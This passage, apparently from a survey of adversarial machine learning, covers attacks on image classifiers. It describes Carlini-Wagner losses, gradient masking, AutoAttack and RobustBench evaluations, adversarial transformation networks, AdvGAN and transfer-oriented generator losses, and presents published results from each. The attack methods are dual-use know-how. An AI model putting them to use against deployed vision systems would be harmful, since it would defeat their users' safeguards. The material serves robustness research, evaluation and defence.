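Zᵢ is the logit of class i, so f measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest other logit. If these are 2 and 5, f is 3. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the two logits are equal, and after that only the distance term matters. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit is higher by κ, which gives a more confident wrong label but requires a larger perturbation.

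Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on MNIST, with random target classes, and found that using logits was important. The logit margin succeeded on every image, with a mean L2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but with a mean distance of 4.35. The same margin computed from softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44% of images. Probabilities barely change while the classifier is confident, so c must be huge to start the search, and it is then far too large near the decision boundary.

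The attack writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over v, so it needs no clipping. The tanh formula mattered less than the choice of f. With the logit margin as f, ordinary projection gave a mean distance of 3.41, slightly better than the tanh formula.

On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. For each image, Carlini and Wagner ran a 20-step binary search over c with 10,000 iterations at each value, or 200,000 in total. They note that 1,000 iterations per value usually came close to the same result.

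### A failed attack proves little

An attack can fail even when an adversarial image exists within the budget. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

Defensive distillation is the classic example of a defence that blocked existing attacks without eliminating adversarial images. It trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it had cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images.

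A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, includes one CIFAR-10 network with such a proof for 32.24% of test images. The network classifies 32.64% correctly under the leaderboard's standard attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The most accurate defended classifiers have no comparable proof, so a stronger attack could still lower their scores.

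The one-sidedness can save computation. Scionis and colleagues describe a researcher who has tested classifier A with 12,000 forward and backward passes per image and wants to know whether B is better. If B does worse after 4,000 passes than A did after 12,000, at every perturbation size, the researcher can reject B, because more passes can only lower its measured robustness. This settles the comparison only for that set of attacks, because a different attack might lower A's measured robustness too.

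### Gradient masking

Some defences make the gradients useless for finding adversarial images, even though those images still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen by accident.

The simplest case needs no change to the classifier's decisions. Multiply the logits 2, 1 and 0.1 by 1,000. The ranking is the same, so every label is the same, but the softmax probability of the first class is now 1 to within the precision of the computer, and the others are 0. If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy gradient is

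(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ∇zᵢ

and every coefficient in it has become zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays where it started.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that almost every gradient entry was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD with cross-entropy barely lowered the defence's accuracy, but dividing the logits by a constant before the attack made PGD much more effective.

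Other defences insert flat or discontinuous operations, whose derivatives are zero or misleading. A black-box attack that beats the gradient attacks suggests that the gradients are faulty, because an attacker who has the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would not depend on the skill or patience of the person running it. PGD results vary with the step size, and the best step size varies with the classifier. An author testing a new defence also has little reason to tune the attack hard. Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

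- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It runs for 100 iterations.
- **Targeted APGD** uses a different loss and tries, for 100 iterations each, the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation, treating the boundary between the correct class and a target as locally flat. It tries the same nine targets.
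- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. With 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. In the one-pixel example above, PGD with a fixed step size of 0.02 would alternate between a = 0.02 and a = 0.04 forever. Halving the step size to 0.01 lets it reach the peak at 0.03.

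The loss in targeted APGD is a variant of the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form this is

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0.1, with the first class correct, it is −1/1.9, or about −0.53. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves it at −0.53, so a defence cannot flatten this loss by scaling its logits. The choice of loss had more effect than the improved step rule. Across 43 classifiers, the best fixed-step PGD left an average of 54.8% of images correct with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. APGD left 54.0% and 48.5%.

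Four of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results show that the attacks fail on different defences. The figures are accuracies under attack at a budget of about 8/255, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
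| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point. The neural level sets network's gradients vanish under cross-entropy. In the k-winners-take-all network, each layer passes on only its largest values. The gradient-free Square Attack does better against this network than any gradient attack, a warning sign of gradient masking.

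Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from published papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. For the remaining classifier, the result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which came from 180 restarts of a PGD variant. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

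### RobustBench and the MeanSparse correction

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every classifier it lists, and its main CIFAR-10 ranking uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It ranks classifiers by a second column, best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted attack. A classifier can therefore fall in the ranking when someone finds a stronger attack on it.

MeanSparse, a method that modifies an already trained network, is the most prominent case. It adds an operator before each activation function to block small variations around a feature's average value (*MeanSparse*, 2024). The operator's output is constant within the blocked range, so its derivative there is zero and a gradient attack gets no signal through it. In April 2026, RobustBench listed the larger MeanSparse network at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest AutoAttack score in the table. An adapted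 attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10% by using APGD with BPDA, which runs the real operator in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

The 2.18-point correction moved MeanSparse from first place to second, behind the network it was built on, which scored 73.71%. A smaller MeanSparse network also fell below its base network, dropping from 72.08% to 68.94% while the base was listed at 71.07%. On these figures, the operator added no robustness to either network and may have removed some. The comparison is not quite even, because the base networks might also score slightly lower under a stronger attack.

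Corrections this large are rare. Only four of the 99 entries had a best-known robust accuracy more than half a point below their AutoAttack score, and all four contain unusual operations. They are the two MeanSparse networks, a network containing a differential equation solver (71.28% to 64.20%), and the k-winners-take-all network (18.50% to 7.40%). RobustBench's column for warning that AutoAttack may be unreliable flagged the last two but neither MeanSparse network. AutoAttack therefore seems dependable for ordinary architectures, though few entries have been tested with an attack designed specifically for them.

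### Comparing attacks at equal cost

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and limited each to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack by its optimality, which is 100% if the attack always finds a perturbation as small as the smallest found by any attack in the benchmark. Under the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored 97.6%, the basic iterative method 94.6% and FGSM 62.9%. FGSM used only about 60 passes, most of them to find the smallest ε that worked.

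An L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 62.5%, no better than FGSM. This attack runs a long search for every value of c, so the limit on passes hurts it, and the result is weak evidence of how well it would do with more time.

An attack's measured strength depends on its code as well as its algorithm. For APGD under the L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes), optimality was 90.9% with the original code and about 26% with another library's version. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of random restarts, which used up the allowance before the attack had tried smaller perturbations. A generator reported to beat PGD may therefore have been compared with a poor implementation of it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* recommends that researchers check an implementation before relying on it.

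Scionis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better mix of attacks could beat AutoAttack with a controlled amount of computation. AutoAttack stops working on an image once one attack succeeds, so the computation it needs varies widely. Under L-infinity, it averaged 192 passes per image on a classifier with no robustness and 6,691 on one of the most robust. They chose their mix using 17 classifiers and tested it on 13 others. At AutoAttack's usual L2 budgets, 4,000 passes were enough to match or beat it on all 13. Under L-infinity, 12,000 passes did so on only 5, though the average difference was 0.2 points. AutoAttack is therefore still hard to improve on under L-infinity, the setting most papers on generators use. Their mix contains only gradient attacks, so it would be a poor test of a defence that masks its gradients.

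Hou and colleagues instead reduced the computation within PGD. After a few steps, the values inside the network hardly change from one step to the next, so their version recomputes a layer only when its input has changed by more than a set threshold. Otherwise it reuses the old output. On ResNet-18, it was stronger than PGD, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM at every amount of computation they tested, with the largest advantage when computation was scarce.

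### What a generator gives up and gains

A generator amortises the search, paying for gradients in training so that each later image is cheap. The price is that one set of weights θ has to serve all images. For the same budget,

average over images of [max over δ of L(x + δ, y)] ≥ max over θ of [average over images of L(x + G_θ(x), y)]

The left side uses the best perturbation for each image, chosen separately. The right side equals it only if a single network produces the best perturbation for every image. In practice the generator has limited capacity and a finite training set, so it will miss some perturbations that a search would find.

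PGD does not reach the left side either. A generator can beat it on a particular image if PGD has too few steps or gets stuck. But a generator can improve little on PGD when the attacker has full access to an undefended classifier, since ten PGD steps at 16/255 already fool ResNet-50 on nearly every image. A generator's strength is easier to judge at smaller perturbation budgets, on defended classifiers, or when the attack is transferred to a different classifier.

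Amortisation can also be partial. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) keeps the forward pass through the classifier but replaces the backward pass with a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the network's internal values. This attack recovers much of FGSM's strength and produces adversarial images 6.3 times as fast. Unlike a generator, it still needs access to the inside of the classifier for every new image.

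## Adversarial transformation networks: the first trained attackers

An adversarial transformation network, or ATN, is a generator that learns to turn any image into an adversarial example for one particular classifier. Baluja and Fischer, then at Google, proposed it in 2017 and compared it to artistic style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. The original style-transfer method ran gradient descent on the pixels of each photograph, but a later one trained a network to do roughly the same job in a single forward pass. An ATN likewise generates an adversarial example in one forward pass instead of running gradient descent on each image. *Learning to Attack* (2018), the conference version of their paper, examines whether one network can learn to attack another that is already trained.

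Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, credit a second group with proposing attack networks at about the same time. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an attack network by Hayes and Danezis that reduced classifiers' accuracy from 99.4% to 0.77% on MNIST and from 91.4% to 6.8% on CIFAR-10.

### The training objective

Baluja and Fischer concentrated on targeted attacks with full access to the victim, and trained one generator per target class. The victim's weights stay frozen throughout. For a generator g, a victim f and a target class t, each training step goes as follows:

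1. Pass the original image x through the victim and record its output probabilities, y = f(x).
2. Edit y so that the target class comes first. The edited list, r(y, t), is what the victim should output after the attack.
3. Pass x through the generator to get an altered image, x′ = g(x).
4. Pass x′ through the victim to get new probabilities, y′ = f(x′).
5. Compute the loss β·L₂(x′, x) + L₂(y′, r(y, t)), where L₂ measures distance.
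6. Send the gradient of this loss back through the victim into the generator, and update only the generator's weights.

The first term of the loss, weighted by the constant β, penalises changes to the image, and the second penalises outputs that differ from the ones the attacker wants. Baluja and Fischer would have preferred an image distance that matches human perception, but they considered L₂ good enough.

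No step uses the image's true label. The attacker needs only the victim's outputs, so it can train on any suitable unlabelled images.

### Reranking

The simplest choice for r(y, t) gives the target class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Baluja and Fischer used a milder version called reranking. It sets the target's probability to α times the current highest, with α above 1, leaves the other probabilities unchanged, and then divides them all by their new sum.

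Suppose the victim outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the target is the third class, and α is 1.5, as in the paper. The third entry becomes 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The entries now sum to 1.8, and dividing by that gives (0.33, 0.17, 0.50). The target now has the highest probability, and the first class is still twice as likely as the second.

A little algebra shows how much less this demands of the generator. Write e for the all-or-nothing list, here (0, 0, 1), and s for the amount that reranking adds to the target's entry, here 0.8. Then

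r(y, t) = (y + s·e) / (1 + s)

The reranked list therefore lies on the straight line from the victim's original output to the all-or-nothing one. In the example it is 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of the way along, so the victim's output has to move 0.50 instead of 1.12.

Keeping the other classes in order requires less change to the image because their probabilities reflect what the image contains. A handwritten 3 looks somewhat like an 8, and an attacker who wants a 7 gains nothing by removing that resemblance. In Baluja and Fischer's example, the victim ranks the classes for an image of a 3 as 3, 8, 5, 0, 4, 1, 9, 7, 6, 2. The ideal attack changes the ranking to 7, 3, 8, 5, 0, 4, 1, 9, 6, 2, moving the 7 to the front and keeping the other classes in order.

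The reranking target also requires less confidence in the wrong label. With α at 1.5, the target class's logit must exceed the next highest by log 1.5, or about 0.41, whereas a probability of 1 would need an infinite gap. Carlini and Wagner's κ sets a similar margin, and raising it requires a larger perturbation. Reranking therefore plausibly needs a smaller perturbation than the all-or-nothing target, though Baluja and Fischer's tables do not compare the two.

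### Two forms of output

An ATN can add a perturbation to the image or redraw the whole image.

The **perturbation** form computes x′ = tanh(x + G(x)), where G is the trainable part and tanh keeps every value in the valid range, between −1 and 1. When the initial weights are small, G(x) is near zero, so training starts from a slightly flattened copy of the original image.

The **re-encoding** form, which Baluja and Fischer call adversarial autoencoding, produces every pixel of the output, so the network must learn both to copy the image and to attack the victim.

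They trained one of their ImageNet generators, which has 3.4 million weights, in both forms to attack Inception ResNet v2. The table gives the share of 1,000 validation images that this network assigned to the target class.

| Output form | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Re-encoding | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |

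The re-encoding form outperformed the perturbation form on every target. The comparison holds the architecture and β fixed, but not the size of the change to the image. The perturbation form preserved more of the original pixels, so some of the gap may come from the re-encoding form making larger changes.

The near-total failure on volcano is odd, because Baluja and Fischer had tuned their settings on that class. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that a perturbation generator starts from images the victim classifies confidently. The gradient there is almost zero, as with the probability-based losses that Carlini and Wagner tried. A re-encoding generator starts from a poor copy of the image, which the victim probably classifies less confidently.

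The two forms also change different parts of the image. The perturbation generators added nearly the same pattern to every image, mostly regardless of its content, along the edges or in a corner. One that targeted soccer balls added a faint piece of a ball in the lower left. Such a generator has in effect learned a universal perturbation, so running a network for each image has little benefit.

The re-encoding generators adapted their changes to each image. They redrew edges imperfectly, which incurred some distance penalty even without an adversarial change, so adding one in the same place increased the penalty only slightly. In a photograph of a dog, many of them left the sky almost untouched and made substantial changes around the edges of the face.

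### The trade-off set by β

On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained ten re-encoding generators, one per target digit, against a small convolutional classifier with 98.6% accuracy. They repeated this for three values of β. The results below are for their simplest design, which has two fully connected layers. They are averaged over the ten targets and exclude images that the classifier already gave the target label.

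| β | Labelled as the target | Original label in second place, among successes | Average change in rank, top five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 69.1% | 91.7% | 0.93 |
| 0.005 | 84.1% | 93.4% | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 95.9% | 95.3% | 1.04 |

Cutting β to a tenth reduced the failure rate from 31% to 4% but made the digits look less like the originals. Reranking worked well for the second-ranked class and less well for lower-ranked classes, which moved by about one place on average.

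Some pairs of digits were harder than the averages indicate. At the highest β, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that their generators could turn into a 1, though they did find some at the two lower values.

Like an L2 budget, β depends on the pixel scale and image size, and also on whether the code sums or averages over pixels, so these values mean little outside this experiment.

### Ten generators in parallel and in series

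Baluja and Fischer trained a generator for each target digit, so they could test whether a single image can be altered to be classified as any digit. They ran the test on 1,000 test digits using a convolutional generator with β set to 0.005, which succeeded on 82.5% of images on average.

In the parallel test, each of the ten generators received the original image. All ten succeeded on 283 of the 1,000 images. One of the ten targets the digit's own label and needs to change almost nothing, so the result depends on the other nine. If their failures were independent, all nine would succeed on about 0.825⁹, or 18%, of images. The actual 28% suggests that failures cluster on certain digits that are hard to change into several of the targets.

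In the series test, the generator for 0 altered the image, the generator for 1 altered the result, and so on up to 9. All ten steps now succeeded on 741 images, but by the ninth step most of the images were badly degraded and usually unrecognisable. The higher count therefore does not necessarily mean the attack was much stronger.

Each generator weakens the strokes that support the current label and adds only a few pixels to support its own target label, because its training also penalised changes. Over ten steps, the original digit fades. The distance penalty could not prevent this because it trained each generator to stay close to its own input, which after the first step was the previous generator's output. The multi-round attack that Fort reran had the same fault. A faded digit is also easier for the next generator to get misclassified, so the 741 is a poor measure of attack strength.

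Applying the generators in series also failed to preserve the order of the other classes. After an 8 has passed through the generator for 0 and then the one for 1, the classifier should rank 1 first, 0 second and 8 third. But the second generator often destroyed the small changes the first had made, because it had not been trained on images that another generator had already altered. Baluja and Fischer suggested training each generator on the outputs of the others if such chains were needed.

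### No fixed budget

The method's main weakness, which Poursaeed and colleagues objected to, is that it sets no fixed bound on the perturbation. On a new image, the only limit is the tanh function, which allows any valid pixel value. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, which introduced a rival generator called AdvGAN, describes the L₂ term as only "aiming to constrain" the image to stay near the original.

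This makes the success rates hard to place beside anyone else's. The 95.9% on MNIST has no ε attached, and Baluja and Fischer showed the loss of quality in pictures without reporting distances. Even a mean distance would have allowed a rough comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack. They could also have chosen an ε, counted every image beyond it as a failure, and reported what was left. (The attack has a separate weakness in that it transferred poorly to other MNIST classifiers unless several took part in training.)

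The original ATN had no perturbation budget. In *CAAD 2018*, Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018) added one by changing the loss functions so that the ATN's images satisfied an L-infinity limit. Their version took second place in the untargeted category of that year's Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses.

### Training classifiers against a generator

Baluja and Fischer thought ATNs might be more useful for defence. Adversarial training at the time protected a classifier only against the attack used in training, and they hoped that more varied examples would protect it more broadly. Their generators did vary in how they altered images. One got a dog classified as a volcano by speckling its face with orange dots, and another got a space shuttle classified as a zebra by darkening the lines on the tarmac.

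They proposed the following procedure but did not try it:

1. Pause the classifier's training and train several ATNs against it, each for a randomly chosen target class.
2. Resume training, with adversarial images in place of a fraction of each batch. Use an image only if it fools the current classifier and its distance from the original is below a threshold.
3. When an ATN stops succeeding, replace it with a new one for another random class.

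An experiment by Hamm and Mehra shows a danger in replacing attackers one after another. They alternated between attacking an MNIST classifier with the fast gradient sign method and retraining it on the attack images. With a perturbation budget of a tenth of the pixel range, the first retraining cut the error on the original attack images to 1.1%, but a fresh attack on the retrained classifier raised the error to 81.6%. After the second retraining, the classifier resisted the latest attack but had lost its resistance to the first, whose images now caused 90.4% error. Even after 80 rounds, when a fresh gradient-sign attack caused only 13.1% error, a newly trained attack network caused 100%.

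Later researchers avoided the rounds by training one generator and one classifier together, as opponents in a game:

min over classifier weights w, max over generator weights θ, of the average of L(f_w(x + G_θ(x)), y)

Here the classifier's training does need the true label y. Hamm and Mehra trained a classifier in this game on MNIST, and its error was 1.0% against the attack network and 10.9% against the gradient-sign method at the same budget. On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks still beat the classifiers that Hamm and Mehra had trained against attack networks. This is consistent with the formula, because the classifier learns to resist the perturbations that one generator can produce, and a search on each image can find others.

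Four later papers trained a generator and a classifier against each other on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of about 8/255. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared a generator that receives only the image, as an ATN does, with one that also receives the classifier's current gradient. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019) updated the generator five times for each update of the classifier, because the classifier otherwise became too strong for it. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) used a generator that produces a range of perturbations for each image, from which training draws at random, and a loss that rewards variety among them. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) used a generator that receives only random noise.

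The table compares the resulting classifiers with ones trained on PGD examples. The last two columns give accuracy under the same attack.

| Work | Generator's input | Accuracy, no attack | Attack | Trained against generator | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | image | 94.5% | PGD, 20 steps | 0.01% | 47.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | image and gradient | 85.8% | PGD, 20 steps | 51.2% | 47.0% |
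| Wang and Yu | image | 91.1% | PGD, 10 steps | 44.3% | 41.2% |
| Dong and colleagues | image | 87.8% | PGD, 100 steps | 51.3% | 49.4% |
| Baytaş and Deb | noise | 94.2% | PGD, 100 steps | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| Baytaş and Deb | noise | 94.2% | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 27.5% | 46.5% |

The attack in the top row is the closest to Baluja and Fischer's idea, and it failed completely. Jiang and colleagues blame the missing gradient. When a generator receives only the image, its information about the classifier comes from its own weights, which are always slightly out of date, whereas the gradient shows where the classifier is weak now.

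That can't be the whole explanation, because Dong and colleagues' generator also receives only the image, and their classifier remained robust. Their emphasis on variety may explain the difference. If the generator has only one output per image, the classifier can learn to resist that output alone, and drawing outputs at random makes this harder. In their tests, rewarding variety more strongly generally improved robustness, up to a point. This fits Baluja and Fischer's hunch about diversity, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

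Some of the apparent wins over PGD training are weak. Wang and Yu's PGD-trained classifier was only 75.3% accurate without any attack, compared with about 87% in the other papers, and the test attack ran for only ten steps. On MNIST, their method scored 87.1%, below PGD training's 92.9%. Baytaş and Deb's classifier was 69.0% accurate under 7 steps of PGD but only 48.6% under 100, while the PGD-trained one fell from 49.7% to 45.3%. Their classifier's accuracy may fall further under a longer attack, and the PGD-trained classifier did better under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

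Dong and colleagues provide the best evidence for generators. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier got it right under every attack they tried. By that measure, their generator-trained classifier scored 50.0% and the PGD-trained one 48.3%. A classifier trained without a generator, by finding a separate range of perturbations for each image, scored 50.6%. They suspect that the generator lacked the capacity to find good perturbations for every image.

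There was better evidence that generators could speed up training. On Jiang and colleagues' hardware, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 1,311 seconds with ten-step PGD, 618 with the generator that receives gradients and 294 with the one that receives only images. But in a 2021 review, Baytaş and Deb judged that classifiers trained against earlier generators had not matched those trained on gradient attacks. None of these papers tried the rotating set of ATNs that Baluja and Fischer had described.

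An attacker can also use the same game, keeping the generator and discarding the classifier. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) trains the two together because a classifier that keeps adapting forces the generator to find perturbations that work on a whole family of classifiers. In theory, the trained generator can then attack any member of that family without querying it.

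## Training losses that made generators stronger

The first generators had no hard limit on perturbation size, and their adversarial examples transferred poorly to other classifiers. Later generators kept the same training loop but changed the loss, at first to address the size and look of the perturbation. Most later changes aimed to improve transfer, often by computing the loss on the classifier's inner layers instead of its output.

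### AdvGAN: a discriminator and a hinge

AdvGAN, the 2018 method of *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network generates images while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, and the first learns to make images that the second accepts. AdvGAN's generator G outputs a perturbation, and its discriminator D compares the perturbed image with unaltered images. The generator minimises

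L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge

- **L_adv** is the logit margin of Carlini and Wagner, which reaches zero when the target class has the highest logit.
- **L_GAN** is log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))), averaged over images. The discriminator maximises this term. (The experiments used a squared-error version, which trains more stably.)
- **L_hinge** is max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), which charges only for the part of the perturbation's L2 size that exceeds c.

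With c = 3, a perturbation of size 2 gets no penalty and one of size 5 gets a penalty of 2. A plain distance penalty applies to both, so it keeps shrinking perturbations that are already small enough.

An ablation on MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, compared three losses.

| Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| L_adv and the L2 norm | 86.2% |
| L_adv and the hinge | 91.1% |
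| L_adv, the hinge and the discriminator | 98.3% |

The loss in the first row resembles Baluja and Fischer's but uses the logit margin instead of reranking. All three losses control the perturbation's L2 size, but the test limits its L-infinity size to 0.3, so something outside the loss, such as clipping, has to enforce that limit. Clipping weakens a perturbation made of a few large changes more than an evenly spread one. Some of the gain may therefore come from perturbations that lose less strength when clipped.

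AdvGAN's discriminator was mainly meant to make the adversarial images realistic, and the evidence that it did so is weaker. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, AdvGAN made Inception-v3 assign all 100 test images to randomly chosen target classes. When 50 people chose the more realistic image from pairs of original and adversarial images, they picked the adversarial one 49.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But 0.01 is only about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and people would probably miss most perturbations that small even if the generator had been trained without a discriminator.

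### Generative adversarial perturbations, for one image or all of them

Poursaeed and colleagues needed no term for size, because they rescale the generator's output to the budget. Their loss depends only on the classifier's output. For an untargeted attack it is

ℓ = −log H

where H is the cross-entropy on the true label. They chose the outer logarithm because it gave good results, and a short calculation suggests why. If the true class has probability p, then H = −log p, and its gradient with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p. At p = 0.99 that is only 0.01, so an image the classifier is sure about contributes almost nothing to training. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by H, which raises it to about 0.99. At p = 0.01, when the attack has already succeeded, the same division cuts the gradient from 0.99 to 0.21. The generator therefore learns mostly from images that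 it has yet to fool.

Minimising log H with the classifier's least likely class as the target worked about equally well. For Inception-v3, the logit margin worked best.

The same design can make a separate perturbation for each image, if the generator receives the image as input, or a single universal perturbation, if it always receives the same random pattern. The table gives fooling rates for both at an L-infinity budget of 10.

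| Classifier | Universal | Image-specific |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |

On VGG-16, the image-specific generator did three points worse than the universal pattern, although it could in principle have matched it by ignoring its input and outputting that pattern every time. Training had therefore stopped well short of the best perturbations. Targeted attacks benefited more from tailoring the perturbation to the image. With ten random target classes on Inception-v3, the average success rate was 52.0% for universal patterns and 89.1% for image-specific ones.

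Under an L2 budget of 2,000, the universal patterns beat the iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on VGG-16 (93.9% against 90.3%) and VGG-19 (94.9% against 84.5%), but lost on ResNet-152 (79.5% against 88.5%).

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, had less trouble with ResNet-152. Under a comparable L2 budget, their generator caused 91.4% error on held-out images, against 90.1% for the iterative method. They start with the perturbation scaled to a tenth of the budget or less and enlarge it whenever the loss stops falling. Their loss is a penalty on the norm plus the margin

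log p_c − maxᵢ≠c log pᵢ

where c is the class the classifier first predicted. The softmax denominators cancel in the subtraction, so this equals the difference between the two logits, and it avoids the vanishing gradients of a confident classifier.

Their generator draws fresh noise each time, so it can produce many different universal patterns. This variety did not weaken the attack. Against VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the error was 66.6% with changing noise and 66.1% with fixed noise.

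### Why a discriminator helped one method and not the other

AdvGAN gained 7.2 points from its discriminator. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator loss but found the results "sub-optimal". They mention this while describing universal patterns and give no figures.

In principle, a discriminator can't raise the best achievable success rate if the budget already fixes which perturbations are allowed. Maximising success alone then gives the strongest attack, and a second goal can only move the generator away from it. The result of Poursaeed and colleagues matches this prediction. AdvGAN's gain must then come from easier training, or from the mismatch between its L2 hinge and its L-infinity test.

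The type of perturbation probably matters too. A universal perturbation is the same on every image, so a discriminator can learn to recognise it, and the generator can avoid detection only by weakening it. AdvGAN's perturbations vary with the image and can blend into its existing features, as on MNIST, where they partly highlighted the original strokes. A digit on a plain background is also much easier for a discriminator to model than an ImageNet photograph.

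These explanations are untested, and testing them properly would require running both methods on the same images with the same hard limit. The later losses in this section don't use a discriminator like AdvGAN's. Several papers still use the term "discriminator" to mean the frozen classifier.

### The relativistic loss

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* replaced the ordinary cross-entropy with one that compares the classifier's outputs before and after the attack. If a is the list of logits for the original image and a′ the list for the altered one, the generator maximises

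cross-entropy(a′ − a, y)

The softmax now operates on the changes in the logits. The gradients with respect to the altered logit of class i are

- ordinary: p′ᵢ − [i = y]
- relativistic: rᵢ − [i = y]

where p′ is the softmax of a′, r is the softmax of a′ − a, and the bracket is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the first class is correct and the attack changes the logits from (8, 2, 0) to (6, 3, 1). The classifier is still right, and p′ for the true class is 0.95, so the ordinary gradient has size 0.05. The changes in the logits are (−2, 1, 1). Their softmax gives the true class only 0.02, so the relativistic gradient has size 0.98.

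The difference is even larger before the image is changed. The ordinary gradient is then about 0.003, while the relativistic gradient is 0.67, because all three logit changes are zero and each class gets a probability of one third. With 1,000 classes, the relativistic gradient would be 0.999. The advantage disappears once the attack succeeds. For example, if the altered logits were (1, 6, 3), both gradients would be about 1.

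The balance between images is more likely to explain the more efficient training than the stronger gradients that the paper credits. Making every gradient twenty times larger would change almost nothing, because the generators were trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Under ordinary cross-entropy, an image on which the generator already fools the classifier can count about twenty times as much as the one in the example, whereas the relativistic loss gives them nearly equal weight. The logarithm of Poursaeed and colleagues corrects the same imbalance differently.

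The ablation used a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152, with a perturbation budget of 10. Switching from ordinary to relativistic cross-entropy raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 79.2% to 87.0%. The rate rose by 6.9 to 8.8 percentage points on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the small convolutional network SqueezeNet.

The gap is larger in the paper's comparison with Poursaeed and colleagues. With full access to VGG-16 and a perturbation budget of 7, the generator trained on paintings had a fooling rate of 95.3%, compared with 66.9% for theirs. The methods differ in more than their loss, though, since one clips each pixel and the other rescales the whole perturbation.

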